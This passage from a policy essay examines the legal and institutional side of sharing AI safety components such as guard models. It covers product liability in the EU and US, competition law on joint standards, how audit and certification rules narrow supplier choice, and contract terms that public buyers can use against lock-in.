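When an AI system fails, the institution that deals with the public is usually the first to be held responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hospital that blamed its guard model for an error would probably be held responsible too.

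Whether the hospital can recover the money depends mostly on its contract. Open-source licences normally offer software without any warranty, and companies that host services often limit what they will pay. An institution that uses a free component may therefore bear the whole loss.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product that contains it, and neither can use a contract to escape an injured person's claim. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for a defect in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The directive probably wouldn't cover ROOST when it gives Coop away, but it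 might well cover a firm that sells a hosted version.

Adapting a component can make a company liable for it. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer. A company that retrains a guard model on medical questions and sells it to hospitals may therefore take over responsibility for it. This protects patients, but it discourages firms that might otherwise have maintained a fork.

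In the US, liability depends largely on state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case did not go to trial.

Sharing also creates a problem for insurers, because one fault in a common filter could bring claims from every hospital using it at once, and a small steward could not pay them. Insurers might charge more to cover the common filter, which would counteract institutions' usual preference for what others use.

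### What competition law allows rivals to agree on

Competitors may develop a standard together. US courts usually weigh a joint standard's benefits against its harm to competition, whereas price-fixing is illegal whatever the justification. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone can take part in developing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is on fair terms.

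Under competition law, how a standard is set can matter as much as what it covers. In 1980, a US fire-safety association voted on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. They had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they had no immunity from competition law, and a plastic pipe maker that had sued them kept the damages it had won. AI developers who packed a committee to keep a rival's guard model out of a safety standard would run a similar risk.

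Companies that agree on safety measures can break the law if they also agree not to do better. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The three had coordinated the size of tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. All of them could have cleaned exhaust beyond the legal minimum, but they agreed not to compete on doing so.

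AI developers face fairly low antitrust risk when they exchange jailbreaks or jointly pay for a guard that anyone may use. The risk would be greater if they agreed on a common threshold that none would tighten, or promised not to buy any other guard. Fear of the law could also stop useful cooperation. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which made it harder for cautious lawyers to approve such projects.

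### How audit and certification rules narrow the choice

A law that requires an audit can lead institutions to use the same tools, even if the law doesn't require any particular one. Auditors prefer components they have examined before because re-examining them takes less time. If, for example, auditing an unfamiliar guard cost $40,000 and auditing a familiar one cost $5,000, a hospital would need a strong reason to pick the unfamiliar one. The EU's harmonised standards have a similar effect.

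Credit ratings show what can happen when the law relies on private judges. In 1975, US regulators began to tie some financial rules to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Three agencies came to issue more than 90% of all ratings, and the companies they rated paid them. Many highly rated securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress later told regulators to remove references to these ratings from their rules.

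Early versions of California's 2025 bill SB 813 took a similar approach. They would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would make a certificate very valuable, so developers would find it hard to refuse the components a certifier preferred. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. These measures could help a hospital choose an auditor, but would not by themselves create more auditors.

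An adopter reading the final text of laws like these, or of Illinois's SB 315, should check whether a certificate reduces liability, who pays the certifier, and whether a component from an unknown supplier can pass certification at a reasonable price. A rule based on tested results ("the chatbot must answer these medical questions safely") allows a wider range of components than one that requires a particular kind of filter.

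The EU AI Act gives companies another reason to choose commercial suppliers. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a company providing such a system will need a written agreement with its component suppliers about information and technical help. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt. The exemption spares volunteers work they couldn't manage, but a cautious compliance officer may prefer a supplier that is required to sign.

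### Public procurement as a lever

A ministry can ask for better terms than a single clinic can, and suppliers may then offer the same terms to everyone. Some existing rules already aim to protect buyers. Under US government guidance from April 2025, federal agencies should protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers, normally with at most two months' notice, but it doesn't help them find a replacement that makes the same judgments.

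A contract for a safety component could include these conditions, each with a check that the buyer can carry out.

| Condition | What the supplier promises | How the buyer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | The buyer can run the component on its own machines | Disconnect it from the supplier for a day |
| Version pinning | A named version stays available for two years, with security repairs | Send the same 1,000 questions every month and compare the verdicts |
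| Records | The buyer owns its logs and can export them in a common format | Load an export into another tool |
| Tested exit | The supplier helps the buyer to move | Send a tenth of requests through a rival for a week each year |
| Change of owner | The terms survive a sale of the company | Have a lawyer read the clause before signing |

Pinning is the condition most likely to disappoint, because a pinned guard is of little use without fixes. ROOST, for example, plans to keep versions without AI features available as it adds those features, but a separate policy will determine how long it supports them.

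A plan to switch to a rival component is also worth little if nobody has tested it. The staff who wrote the original connection may have left, or the rival may have changed its format. A yearly trial would reveal such problems while the old component still works. But the trial costs money every year, and the institution may never need to switch, so its finance department will be tempted to cut it.

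Strict conditions can drive away the suppliers that a ministry wants to encourage. A start-up may be unable to promise two years of repairs, and an open-source project can't bid for a contract because it has no legal department and nothing to sell. The ministry could instead hire a service company to install and maintain the open component, and pay part of the contract money to whoever maintains the code.

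Registries of approved software can help officials find shared components. In November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry, which governments and UN agencies consult. According to ROOST, the review covered areas such as licensing, ownership, documentation and privacy. This information is useful before signing a contract, but officials would still need to test separately whether Coop and its detectors catch the right cases.

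Small institutions can get some of a ministry's bargaining power by buying together. If 20 hospitals shared one engineer at $120,000 a year, each would pay $6,000 for someone who could run the component or replace it with another. Joint buying would also tend to give all 20 the same guard. The hospitals could avoid that by signing with two suppliers and letting each hospital choose, which would keep the second supplier in business and give every hospital an alternative.
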